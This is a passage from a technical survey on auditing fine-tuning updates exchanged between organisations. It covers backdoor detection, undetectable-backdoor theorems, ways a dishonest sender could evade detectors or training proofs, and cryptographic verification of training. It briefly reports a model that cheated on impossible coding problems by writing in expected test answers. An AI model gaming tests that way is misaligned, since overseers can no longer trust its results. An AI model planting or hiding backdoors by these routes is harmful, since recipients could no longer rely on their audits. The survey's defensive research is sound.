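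- It failed to draw the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

A more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence. Every AuditBench model had a hidden behaviour, and the agent worked from that premise, so the success rates don't show a recipient how often it would wrongly report one in a harmless update. With ten guesses per model, it could easily do so.

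### What a sparse autoencoder for the base model can miss

Training a sparse autoencoder on a large model takes a lot of compute, so a recipient would probably want to reuse one already trained on the base model. This should work if the update strengthens a feature the base model already had, as training on insecure code did with the "toxic persona" feature. If the update adds something new, the autoencoder may have no feature for it.

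Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, tested this on Gemma 2 9B, for which Google DeepMind has published a set of sparse autoencoders called Gemma Scope. He trained four adapters of different ranks on 10,000 general instructions. For each, he computed the difference between the activations with and without the adapter, then checked how well Gemma Scope could rebuild it:

relative error = ‖difference − reconstruction‖ / ‖difference‖

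Gemma Scope's errors at the six layers tested were between 1.13 and 2.46, all worse than the score of 1 that a reconstruction of all zeros would get. To fix this, Prasanth K trained new autoencoders on the differences themselves. Their errors on fresh text were between 0.34 and 0.65, 46% to 86% lower than Gemma Scope's.

The remedy makes sense, but the evidence that it is needed is weak. Gemma Scope was trained on complete activations, so it might reconstruct a difference between activations badly even if it had all the right features. A fairer test would reconstruct each model's activations and then subtract one reconstruction from the other. Prasanth K also reports that the adapters did not change the model's answers to his test prompts, so he could not check whether the new features affected behaviour.

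Prasanth K also compared the new features with Gemma Scope's and found an average best cosine similarity of 0.071. Random directions would score about 0.067, because each new feature had 16,384 candidates to match in a space of 3,584 dimensions. The two sets of features therefore look almost unrelated. He uses zero as the chance value, which is right only for a single random pair. The low similarity could mean that the adapter added something new, or that two separately trained autoencoders rarely agree. He did not train a second autoencoder on the base model to find out.

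Another option is a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features from both models' activations. Its training favours features that help reconstruct the activations of both models, so it tends to overlook features that exist in only one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tries to correct this by dividing the features in advance, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares a standard crosscoder with an autoencoder trained on the differences between the models' activations, as in Prasanth K's remedy.

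All these tools learn from the text that the recipient runs through the models, so they can miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't in that text. The recipient would also have to train them again for each new update. Prasanth K needed 24 autoencoders to cover four adapters at six layers.

### When updates keep arriving

A test result applies only to the weights that were tested. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) points out that if a model learned continuously from its users, a safety evaluation of it would soon be out of date. Organisations that exchange updates face a milder version of this problem because they can stop and test between updates, but this becomes impractical if updates arrive quickly. The drug companies training OpenFold3, for example, merged their updates after every ten training steps for almost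 a month.

Frequent testing also gives a bad update more chances to pass. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 prompts without a failure. If the sender submits 20 such updates and the recipient tests each one on new prompts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Reusing prompts would save effort, but the sender might learn what they are and train on them.

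Small changes can also add up. Suppose the second hospital accepts any update that lowers the model's refusal rate by less than half a percentage point from the previous version. After 20 updates, the rate could have fallen by almost ten points without breaking the rule. The hospital should therefore compare each new version with the model it originally approved as well as with the last one. The Oxford Martin article similarly suggests setting a bound on drift from the evaluated model and running a new evaluation when the model exceeds it. It also proposes keeping logs of what each update taught the model, but says none of these measures is fully developed.

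Testing each update separately is not enough if the recipient plans to merge them. Let f be any score that depends smoothly on the weights, and let e₁ and e₂ be the changes in that score when the recipient applies updates Δ₁ and Δ₂ one at a time. For small updates, applying both gives approximately

f(θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂) ≈ f(θ₀) + e₁ + e₂ + Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, which records how changing one weight alters the effect of changing another. Separate tests measure e₁ and e₂. The last term appears only when both updates are present, and it can be harmful even if each update is harmless by itself.

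In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four public adapters (for maths, code, general language and medicine) into Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | School maths | Writing code |
|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| All four added at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| All four added at half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% |

Adding adapters for maths and code made the model worse at both. Some of the adapters lowered scores even when used alone, so interaction between adapters doesn't explain the whole drop. Halving their strength restored the maths score but only part of the coding score, and would also weaken whatever the recipient wanted from each adapter. Merging adapters can also bring back unwanted behaviour. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that it can make a model's intermediate reasoning leak into its answers, and traced this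 to conflicts in the final layers.

A recipient with ten adapters could apply them in 1,023 combinations, far too many to test. It can instead test only the combination it will use, and test again whenever the combination or the strengths change. Before testing, it should make two quick checks that Aharon and colleagues recommend: that the adapter was made for exactly this base model, and that it changes the weights by more than a negligible amount. Only 7.5% of a random sample of 80 public adapters passed both. In a separate experiment, including one adapter made for Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1 increased the loss in school maths from 9.2 to 21.7 percentage points. The checks don't test whether an adapter is safe, and one with a backdoor can easily pass both.

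## Could a dishonest sender hide something that no audit finds?

A dishonest sender would try to design an update that evades the audit method being used, but most of the tests described so far did not use updates designed that way. Theorists have proved that, for some simple kinds of network, a sender can plant a backdoor that no practical audit can detect, even if the auditor can inspect every weight, provided standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The proofs do not yet apply to language models in any usable form, but they show what a recipient has to assume before calling an update clean.

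### What the undetectability theorems prove

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's test data, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly.

Their definition compares honest training with a dishonest procedure that produces a key as well as a model. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell which of the two procedures produced a given model. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the algorithm may examine.

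Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier from an inspector who can only submit inputs and read the answers. Even if the inspector could also query the clean version of the model, they could not feasibly find a single input on which the two differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

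The recipient of an update also has the weights, and this theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor would stay hidden from someone who inspects them. The recipient might therefore notice suspicious extra components in the network, but still could not find an input that activates them.

The stronger theorem covers an inspector who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. It applies to two methods of training networks with a single hidden layer, whose weights are set at random and not changed by training. For one method, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, an assumption also behind much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. For the other, it assumes that nobody can quickly find a planted clique, a group of points all linked to one another and hidden among many randomly linked points.

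In both cases, anyone with an efficient detector could also use it to solve the hard problem efficiently. The result therefore applies to detectors nobody has invented yet, as co-author Michael Kim points out in IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*. It also applies to existing detectors, including those that look for unusual singular values.

In the stronger theorem, the dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers, so a training proof that did not cover the randomness would miss the backdoor. This backdoor's weakness is that anyone who sees one altered input can then alter others. The query-only backdoor lacks this weakness, because seeing altered inputs does not help someone without the key make new ones.

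A cautious recipient might train the model a little further, hoping to disrupt anything the audit missed. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that this can fail too, because any network has an equivalent version, one layer deeper, that further training by the usual method does not change. This result does not carry over directly to weight updates, which cannot add a layer to the recipient's model. The researchers left open whether backdoors that remain hidden under full inspection can also survive further training.

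### The distance to language models

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends undetectability under full inspection to deep feedforward networks, which pass their input through many layers in one direction. Its guarantee is statistical, so unlimited computing power would not help the inspector. A 2024 result for language models relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that, if two programs of the same size do the same job, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Cryptographers believe that such scrambling is possible, but the existing constructions are far too inefficient for practical use.

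A narrower result applies to transformers. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), Draguns and colleagues (2024) showed that a transformer's weights can hold a backdoor that an inspector cannot efficiently trigger, even with full access. They did not claim that the inspector would fail to notice anything odd.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A recipient that cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game:

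1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f at x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which. It can examine the function in full.

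With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is about

max(½, 1 − c · d · ε)

where c is a constant and d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination.

The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from the sample, and uses it to predict the output for the input in question. It repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function. This works because f* must match f almost everywhere but differ from it at a randomly chosen point, and a newly learned function is unlikely to differ from f at that same point.

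Suppose ε is one in a million and d is 1,000. The defender would use samples of about 200,000 inputs and, by the proof, would have at most about a 1.5% chance of failure. If d were a million, the same calculation would give no useful limit on that chance. For a large neural network, d is usually at least comparable to the number of weights, so the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion. An adapter with few parameters should belong to a smaller class, which is a theoretical reason to limit what an update may contain.

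The general method is also far too slow to run. If an efficient learning algorithm exists for the class, the defender can use that instead, which makes defence efficient too. Defence is sometimes easier than learning, as with decision trees. A decision tree reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions, and the defender need only check whether the input followed an unusually long chain.

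Christiano and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all logic circuits of manageable size. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits. The researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated functions in their proof, but a dishonest sender could use other methods.

The favourable results also depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker chose it, the defender could not tell which function was the original, since each could be an altered version of the other. The game reasonably models a sender who wants to exploit other people's requests, but it is much less suitable for a sender who can put a chosen trigger in its own request.

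### What poisoned examples can plant

A sender can plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted response. Kaneko proves that a backdoor planted only through the labels on such examples cannot have cryptographic protection. Every backdoor contains a rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. Planting the backdoor through labels requires the model to learn this rule from the examples, so a rule too hard to learn from examples cannot be planted this way. If the sender does plant the rule, a recipient with the same number of correctly labelled examples can recover it by running the same training.

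Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. He first trained each model to give a fixed response to triggers, as a sender would. He then trained a fresh copy to recognise the triggers from the same number of labelled examples, as a recipient might. The table gives their accuracy on new inputs, where 0.5 is chance.

| What makes an input a trigger | Sender's model | Recipient's model |
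|---|---|---|
| The number at one secret position in a list | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| A secret calculation on all 16 numbers in the list | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Both rules about numbers were secret, but the recipient uncovered all except the hard one, which the sender's models had not learned either. Those models sorted their own training examples under the hard rule with an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87, so they had memorised many examples without finding the rule.

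A recipient does not normally have a collection of labelled triggers. Kaneko tried to produce one with Piccolo, a program that searches a model for likely triggers. When the trigger was one or two particular strings, the recipient needed no more examples than it did with perfect labels. When ten strings had to appear together, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search was also given the response that the backdoor produced, which a real recipient might not know.

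The theorem does not cover a sender who edits the weights directly, manipulates the random numbers, or tailors the training inputs to a secret key. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses a route other than the labels. A training proof that ruled out the other routes would therefore be useful even if nobody could read the update, because it would limit the sender to backdoors that a recipient could in principle reconstruct if the recipient could get the examples.

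### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show that a recipient can sometimes remove a backdoor it cannot detect. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers on a clock face with n hours, but gives wrong answers for a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, then uses it again to add the two results, so that u cancels out. If each of the three steps has a 15% chance of going wrong, the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and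 the user doesn't have to find out which inputs were faulty.

A recipient can clean a model in a similar way if the right answer for one input follows from the right answers for others. Suppose the right answers are close to a linear formula in n measured quantities. To check the model's answer for an input x*, the recipient queries the model at two random points on a straight line with x* and extends the line through those two answers to x*. The recipient repeats this several times and takes the median result. Even if the sender has corrupted the model's answers at x* and everywhere near it, the recipient is unlikely to query any of those inputs.

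This method needs no new training data, and the number of questions does not grow with n, but it magnifies ordinary errors. In the basic version, for an input with n quantities, the model's usual answers must be 20n times as accurate as the answer the recipient wants, or 2,000 times for 100 quantities. Goldwasser and colleagues have a version for polynomial formulas, where the errors grow much faster. Another version, for functions of yes-or-no inputs such as shallow decision trees, gives the recipient an entire clean model.

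The recipient can therefore remove what a sender has hidden without detecting it, if it knows enough about the right answers. It can check the model's average accuracy itself on a random sample. But it has to assume that the right answers follow the pattern, and the methods also require a known distribution of inputs. The researchers show that without such assumptions, cleaning a model through queries in general takes no less work than training a new one.

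Nobody has found a comparable pattern in language, so the second hospital cannot combine its model's answers to random other questions to work out how the model should describe a particular chest scan.

### Testing a detector against someone who knows it

In the game that Christiano and colleagues study, the attacker knows the detection method before choosing anything. A test of a real detector is adaptive if the attacker also knows the method. Suppose a detector catches 98 out of 100 known backdoors. If senders choose among them at random, the detector misses 2% of the time. But a sender who can run the detector before sending the update will choose one of the two backdoors it misses, so the detector will miss every time.

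In one defence from the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, the recipient adds random noise to each input several times and averages the classifier's answers, so that a very small change to the input has little effect. This provably works if the change is much smaller than the noise. A sender who knows the noise level can build a backdoor that needs a larger change, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The recipient could add more noise, but enough of it would also ruin the classifier's answers to honest inputs.

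The detectors described earlier have had little testing of this kind. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test evasion. Kabra and colleagues partly tested it by using backdoors trained to look normal on known statistics, but a sender who knew about the Weight Oracle would try to evade that instead.

Defences can fail even when nobody is trying to evade them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same conditions to compare attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning. A defence designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. Some older attacks were also much less effective against newer models, so a defence tested only against those attacks could look better than it is. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) describe the practical contest between attackers and defenders as a game of cat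 and mouse in which neither side has a clear advantage.

A more informative test would give a separate team the detector's code and alarm settings, let them try to get a backdoor past it, and report the worst result as well as the average. The team should not know the random choices that the recipient will make after an update arrives. In a real exchange, the second hospital can protect those choices by asking for the update's cryptographic hash before it draws its test prompts, so that the first hospital cannot tailor the update to them. This does not make a rare trigger any more likely to appear among the prompts. The separate team's test is also limited, because it covers only the tricks that the team thought of.

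If the second hospital finds an input that reliably triggers a backdoor, it can prove the backdoor exists by running that input again. A clean audit doesn't prove that the update has no backdoor unless the hospital also assumes something about the sender or limits what the update can do. The hospital can enforce some limits itself, such as a drift bound, but they would have to be very tight for any of these theorems to apply. It cannot check from the file alone that the sender used only the stated examples and chose its random numbers honestly, so it also needs evidence about the training.

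## Can the sender prove how the update was made?

A sender can prove much about how it made an update, sometimes without showing the recipient any of the training data. A signature identifies the file, a drift proof limits the kind of change it contains, and a training proof links it to a stated dataset and procedure. Stronger claims take more work to prove, and several published guarantees are weaker than their designers claim.

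### Signing more than the file

The signature described earlier covers the hash of one file. A sender can instead sign a short record that also lists hashes of the base model, the dataset and the training settings. The recipient can then confirm that it is adding the update to the right base model, as Aharon and colleagues recommend.

A dataset may hold hundreds of thousands of examples, so the sender usually hashes it as a Merkle tree. The sender hashes each example, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an example is in a set of 200,000, the sender supplies at most 18 other hashes, without showing any other example. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, include each example's source, licence and preprocessing in its hash. Their trainer publishes the root before training begins, so it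 cannot swap the data afterwards.

A root published in this way is a commitment. The sender can't change the committed data after publishing the root, and the recipient can't read the data from it. Most of the proofs below start with commitments and then establish something about the committed data.

### Proving that the change is limited

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a statement is true without learning anything else. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) uses such proofs to show that an update stays within a limit on its size, its rank, or the number of weights it changes. A recipient with the base model and the update can measure all three directly, so the proofs are more useful to someone who never sees the weights, such as a regulator, or to a recipient who wants some assurance before paying for the file.

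The rank proof shows how someone can check a matrix without seeing it. Take a tiny update with 2 and 6 in its top row and 1 and 3 in its bottom row. It has rank 1, because it is the column (2, 1) multiplied by the row (1, 3). Now use the four entries as the coefficients of a polynomial:

P(X, Y) = 2 + 6Y + X + 3XY = (2 + X)(1 + 3Y)

A rank-1 matrix always splits into one product like this, and a rank-r matrix into a sum of r products. The proof then goes as follows:

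1. The sender writes the base matrix and the updated matrix as polynomials, P₀ and P*, and commits to both. It also commits to r pairs of factors, fₖ and gₖ.
2. The checker picks a random point (x, y). In practice a hash of the commitments supplies the point, so the two parties need not exchange messages.
3. The sender reveals the value of each polynomial at that point, with a short proof that the value matches the commitment.
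4. The checker tests whether P*(x, y) − P₀(x, y) = Σ fₖ(x)gₖ(y).

At x = 5 and y = 4, the polynomial for the small update equals 91, and so does the product of its factors, 7 × 13. If the sender had secretly changed the 3 to a 4, the polynomial would equal 111 instead of 91. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, and the sender has to commit to its factors before it knows which point will be checked. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, with the number system that Shang and Chen use, a false claim would pass less than once in 10⁷⁰ attempts.

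The test is exact, so an honest sender can fail it. Rounding errors from merging an adapter usually raise the rank of the weight difference far above the adapter's. To avoid this, the sender would have to commit to the unrounded weights, and the recipient would have to make sure it gets those weights.

Shang and Chen report these costs for a single block of weights:

| What the sender proves | Size of proof | Time to check |
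|---|---|---|
| The change is below a size limit | 20–40 KB | 14 milliseconds |
| The change has rank 8 or less | 4–10 KB | 5 milliseconds |
| At most 100 weights changed | 3–5 KB | 9 milliseconds |

A proof for a whole model with 7 billion parameters took 8.2 minutes to produce on one graphics processor. The proof was 3.8 MB and took about a third of a second to check. A general-purpose proof of the same comparison would have exceeded 1 GB.

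The size proof is much less reliable than the rank proof. The sender adds up all the entries of the update, giving each a random plus or minus sign, and proves that the total is below a threshold. It repeats this many times with new random signs. A total can be large by chance, so the threshold has to be high, at more than six times the size limit for the error rate that Shang and Chen quote. If a sender changes only one weight, by six times the limit, every total equals plus or minus that change, and the update passes every time. Shang and Chen report that the proof rejects almost any update more than 10% over the limit, but their construction cannot guarantee this.

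An honest sender could also fail, because the limit applies to the update's strongest direction, while the random totals depend on all its directions together. An update that spreads its change evenly over many directions can respect the limit and still exceed the threshold. The mistake is applying a bound for one measure of size, the square root of the sum of squares, to the size of the strongest direction, which is often much smaller.

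Shang and Chen also argue that limits of this sort are unavoidable. They claim that if the permitted changes follow no simple pattern, a proof that is secure against a cheating sender with unlimited computing power must be roughly as long as the model. They derive this from a problem in which two people each hold a long string and must decide, after a single message, whether the strings differ in few places or many.

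The theorem cannot be right as stated. It assumes the checker has both models, and anyone with both can count the differences without a proof. The derivation also requires one person to compute a proof from both strings while holding only one. It is safe to draw the more modest conclusion that proofs take much less computation to produce when the change follows a simple pattern, such as low rank. Shang and Chen accept that short proofs exist for any kind of change if the checker is willing to rely on cryptographic assumptions.

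The more important question is whether a drift bound would keep out harmful changes. Shang and Chen expect backdoors to need larger, denser or higher-rank changes than honest fine-tuning does. In their example, the agreement allows rank 4 and the backdoor needs rank 20. The backdoored rank-16 adapters and the rank-1 adapter that caused broad misalignment, described earlier, are evidence against this expectation. When the training method isn't known in advance, Shang and Chen suggest allowing twice the rank used in training. For a rank-8 adapter, a dishonest sender would then have eight spare directions in every matrix.

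The limits also add up over a series of updates. Shang and Chen propose a chain of proofs, one for each new version of a model, so that a failed proof disqualifies every later version. But 20 updates that each meet a rank limit of 8 can produce a total change of rank 160. To limit the total change, the parties would need a second proof comparing the latest version with the original.

Shang and Chen state that their proofs do not certify behaviour and that a sender can do harm within the permitted limits. They present the proofs as a supplement to testing.

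### Re-running part of the training

In the oldest of these schemes for proving training, the recipient checks the sender's training by repeating some of it. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed the scheme in *Proof-of-Learning* to settle disputes over who owns a stolen model and whether a hired worker did the training it was paid for. During training, the prover saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples it used in each batch, a signature of the data, and settings such as the learning rate. The checker picks some of the intervals, loads the weights saved at the start of each, repeats the training steps, and compares the result with the weights saved at the end.

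Jia and colleagues argue that faking such a record would take at least as much computing as honest training, because a forger who starts from the finished weights would have to work backwards through gradient descent.

Checking only some of the steps saves work but can miss a small fraud. If the sender falsified 1% of the steps and the checker repeats 100 steps chosen at random, the chance of missing every false one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Repeating 300 steps lowers it to about 5%.

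A worse weakness was that the scheme's checker had to accept any result within some distance of the recorded one. Two honest runs rarely produce exactly the same weights, because processors add numbers in varying orders and round differently. *vTune* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) reports that a separate team in 2022 and the scheme's own designers in 2023 found practical attacks that exploit this allowance. The designers also conceded that nobody could yet prove such a check secure.

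Even a sound version would not suit the two hospitals. To repeat a training step, the second hospital would need the patients' reports used in that step, which the first hospital cannot give it. The scheme is also meant to show that someone did the work, whereas the second hospital wants to know what the work consisted of. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) later addressed that question more directly, with tools for verifying a model's training data.

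### Proving every training step

A zero-knowledge training proof removes the need to repeat anything. In the system that Akgül and colleagues designed for LoRA adapters, the sender does the following:

1. It commits to the dataset, the base model and a manifest. The manifest lists the rules for choosing examples, the adapter's rank and position, the learning-rate schedule and the other settings.
2. It selects a batch of examples and proves that they all belong to the committed dataset.
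3. It computes the loss and the change to the adapter, and proves that both follow from the batch and the manifest. It also proves that the rest of the model stayed frozen.
4. It links this step to the one before, so that it cannot skip, repeat or reorder steps.
5. It combines the proofs for all the steps into one short proof.

The link in step 4 is another hash:

hₜ₊₁ = H(hₜ, H(Δₜ), ηₜ, detailsₜ)

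Here hₜ is the fingerprint before step t, Δₜ is the change made in that step, ηₜ is the learning rate, and the details include the batch and the step number. If the sender alters any step, every later fingerprint changes.

Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it, as a classic test for matrix multiplication shows. To confirm that AB = C for three 4096 by 4096 matrices, the checker picks a random vector r and tests whether A(Br) = Cr. This takes about 50 million multiplications, while computing AB directly takes 69 billion. If C is wrong, a random r will almost certainly expose the error. Modern proof systems build on related ideas and also hide the matrices.

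Other operations in a language model, such as the one that turns scores into probabilities, are harder to express in this form. Akgül and colleagues approximate them with lookup tables and store all numbers to a fixed precision. The approximations had little effect on quality. With a rank-8 adapter, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 2.2% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

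| Training set-up | Time to prove one step |
|---|---|
| Rank 4, passages of 2,048 tokens | 12.2 seconds |
| Rank 8, passages of 2,048 tokens | 16.8 seconds |
| Rank 16, passages of 2,048 tokens | 31.2 seconds |
| Rank 8, passages of 4,096 tokens | 40.0 seconds |

Their larger dataset had 200,000 examples. In batches of 64, one pass takes 3,125 steps, so at rank 8 the proofs would take almost 15 hours if the sender produced them one after another. The final proof was 4.1 MB, and a laptop checked it in 181 milliseconds, so the second hospital would have almost no work to do.

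These times are hard to judge because Akgül and colleagues don't name the language model they trained or give its size. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues that needed 15 minutes per step for an image model with about 10 million parameters. Training only an adapter leaves the sender fewer weight changes to prove, but the proof still has to cover the calculations that pass through the frozen part of the model. Akgül and colleagues' result is more than 50 times faster, on what is presumably a much larger model, so it needs confirmation from another group.

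The proof also allows some error at each step because of the approximations. As Akgül and colleagues describe it, the check accepts each new weight if it is within a set tolerance of the correct value, which is at least 0.003 at their default settings. Adapter training commonly moves a weight by only 0.0001 or 0.0002 per step. If the check works exactly as described, a sender could move the weights wherever it liked, a little at a time, and pass at every step. Proof-of-Learning failed because of a similar allowance. When Akgül and colleagues changed the learning rate and another setting partway through, the proof failed at once. This shows that the system compares the settings with the manifest, but they do not report an attack that exploits the tolerance.

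Another gap is that a sender can plant the hidden backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) by manipulating only the random numbers used in training. Akgül and colleagues offer a public mode, in which a shared seed determines every batch, so the checker can recompute which examples each one contained. In their private mode, the sender proves that each batch came from the dataset but keeps the selection secret. This protects the data better and adds about 6% to the proving time, but it also hides the seed. A sender who chooses the seed can try thousands and keep whichever has the effect it wants.

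The two hospitals could prevent this by choosing the seed together. The first commits to a random number, the second replies with one of its own, and a hash of both becomes the seed, so neither can control it. The seed should also determine the adapter's starting weights, because a hash of those weights shows only that they stayed the same, not that the sender picked them at random. The first hospital could still abandon a run that turned out badly for it and ask to start again, so the agreement should limit the number of attempts.

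In a federation with many updates to prove, like the one that trained OpenFold3, checking only a sample saves computation. Akgül and colleagues simulated 200 participants and checked 10% of their training steps. Within two rounds, this had a more than 99% chance of catching participants who altered the learning rate or used forbidden data. That result depends on repeated cheating, since a participant who falsifies a single step has a 90% chance of escaping a 10% check. The method also covers only adapters and small parts of the full weights, because proving full fine-tuning still takes too much computation.

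### Testing for a planted phrase

Zhang and colleagues designed vTune for customers who send a dataset to a fine-tuning company and suspect that the company may not have done the fine-tuning. The customer copies fewer than 1% of the examples, puts a trigger phrase at the end of each copied question and a signature phrase at the start of each copied answer, and adds the copies to the dataset. After getting the model back, the customer asks it roughly ten questions containing the trigger and counts how many answers begin with the signature.

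This method uses a backdoor for a legitimate purpose. It adds about 1% to the training work and can be used on models whose weights the customer never sees, including GPT-4. The signature never appeared in answers to 100 ordinary questions.

To measure the strength of the evidence, Zhang and colleagues suppose that a cheating company knows how the customer generated the signature and guesses the likeliest phrase. If p is the probability that the guess is right, they calculate the chance of at least k successes in N tests as

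Σ C(N, j) pʲ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to N

For instance, if p is 1 in 10,000 and all ten tests succeed, the formula gives 10⁻⁴⁰, the order of magnitude they report.

The formula wrongly treats the ten tests as independent. Every test uses the same signature, so a company that guesses it will pass all ten. The chance of passing by a lucky guess is therefore p, or 1 in 10,000 in this example. Passing is still good evidence, but asking more questions does not make it stronger. Zhang and colleagues also estimate p from 1,600 sample phrases, which may not include the most likely one.

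The second hospital could adapt the test by giving the first hospital some marked examples to include in its training. A positive result would show that the training used those examples, but not what else the first hospital had added. The update would also now contain a backdoor that both hospitals knew about.

### Relying on the processor

An enclave offers a less mathematical kind of training proof. It is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that runs a program while shielding it from the rest of the computer, including the computer's owner. A training run in one could work like this:

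1. The hospitals agree on a training program, and each computes its hash.
2. The first hospital's processor loads the program into the enclave and takes its own hash of it.
3. The program hashes the dataset, carries out the training, and hashes the finished update.
4. The processor signs a report containing all three hashes, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
5. The second hospital checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the hashes with the agreed program and the file it received.

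The second hospital never sees the reports the model trained on, and the program can train in the usual way, without fixed precision or lookup tables. But both hospitals have to trust the manufacturer. If someone extracts the key from a chip, they can sign a report about a training run that never happened. Attackers may also be able to infer some of the data from outside the enclave, for example by measuring how long operations take. The signed report is also reliable only if the program is sound, so someone at the second hospital has to read the code and make sure that it doesn't load a second dataset without hashing it.

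Akgül and colleagues combined the two approaches. They ran the software that selects the examples and records each step inside an Intel or ARM enclave, and used the zero-knowledge proof for the arithmetic. The enclave added 3% to 6% to the running time. This figure does not measure the overhead of relying on hardware alone, because the intermediate results of training stayed outside the enclave. To protect everything, the sender would also need graphics processors with the same kind of isolation.

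### What a proven process says about content

Suppose all these proofs worked perfectly. The second hospital would then know that

Δ = T(θ₀, D, s)

where T is the training program, θ₀ the base model, D the dataset and s the random seed. It would know exactly where the update came from, but it would have no new way to read it. Even if the first hospital handed over the program, the data and the seed, the second could only run the training again and get the numbers it already had.

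The equation does support some conclusions about facts. If a patient's record number appears nowhere in D, the model almost certainly did not learn it from this training, because the number is arbitrary and can't be worked out from other data. An inspector allowed to search the first hospital's data could therefore rule out many specific disclosures, and the proof would assure the second hospital that the search covered all the training data. Without a proof, the first hospital could show the inspector a clean dataset and train on another.

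The argument about record numbers does not extend to behaviour, because a model can acquire a behaviour that no training example demonstrates. This happens in emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, and in both cases the sender could truthfully prove that it had used the stated data. The argument does not extend to internal features either, because training can strengthen a feature that the base model already had, and nobody can identify which one by searching the dataset.

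The proof also relies on how the sender labels its data. Akgül and colleagues' system lets the parties set quotas, such as at most 600 medical examples in each pass, and proves that the training respected them. But the system counts labels, which the sender assigns before committing to the dataset. If the sender labels a medical report "general", the report counts towards the wrong quota and the proof still succeeds. The proof also stops the sender from adding poisoned examples after committing to the dataset, but not from including them beforehand.

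Proof of the training process could still help an investigator test what a group of examples taught the model. The sender would repeat the training with the same program and seed but without those examples, and prove the second run as well. If the original model reveals patients' names and the new one does not, the omitted examples were probably responsible. Akgül and colleagues describe a similar procedure for removing data after training, in which the sender replays only the affected steps and issues a new proof, but they do not report trying it. The investigator would need to know which examples to leave out and which behaviour to compare.

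## Can an update be made or trimmed to hold only the agreed concepts?

A training proof records how the sender made an update but does not change what the update contains. Other methods try to control the contents. A sender can collect unwanted knowledge in particular weights and then delete them, or restrict which internal features the training may change. A recipient can try to remove the unwanted part of a finished update. Some of these methods work well in experiments, but someone must first specify which data, features or directions are unwanted. Removing unwanted material also tends to damage any wanted material that closely resembles it.

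### Storing unwanted knowledge where the sender can delete it

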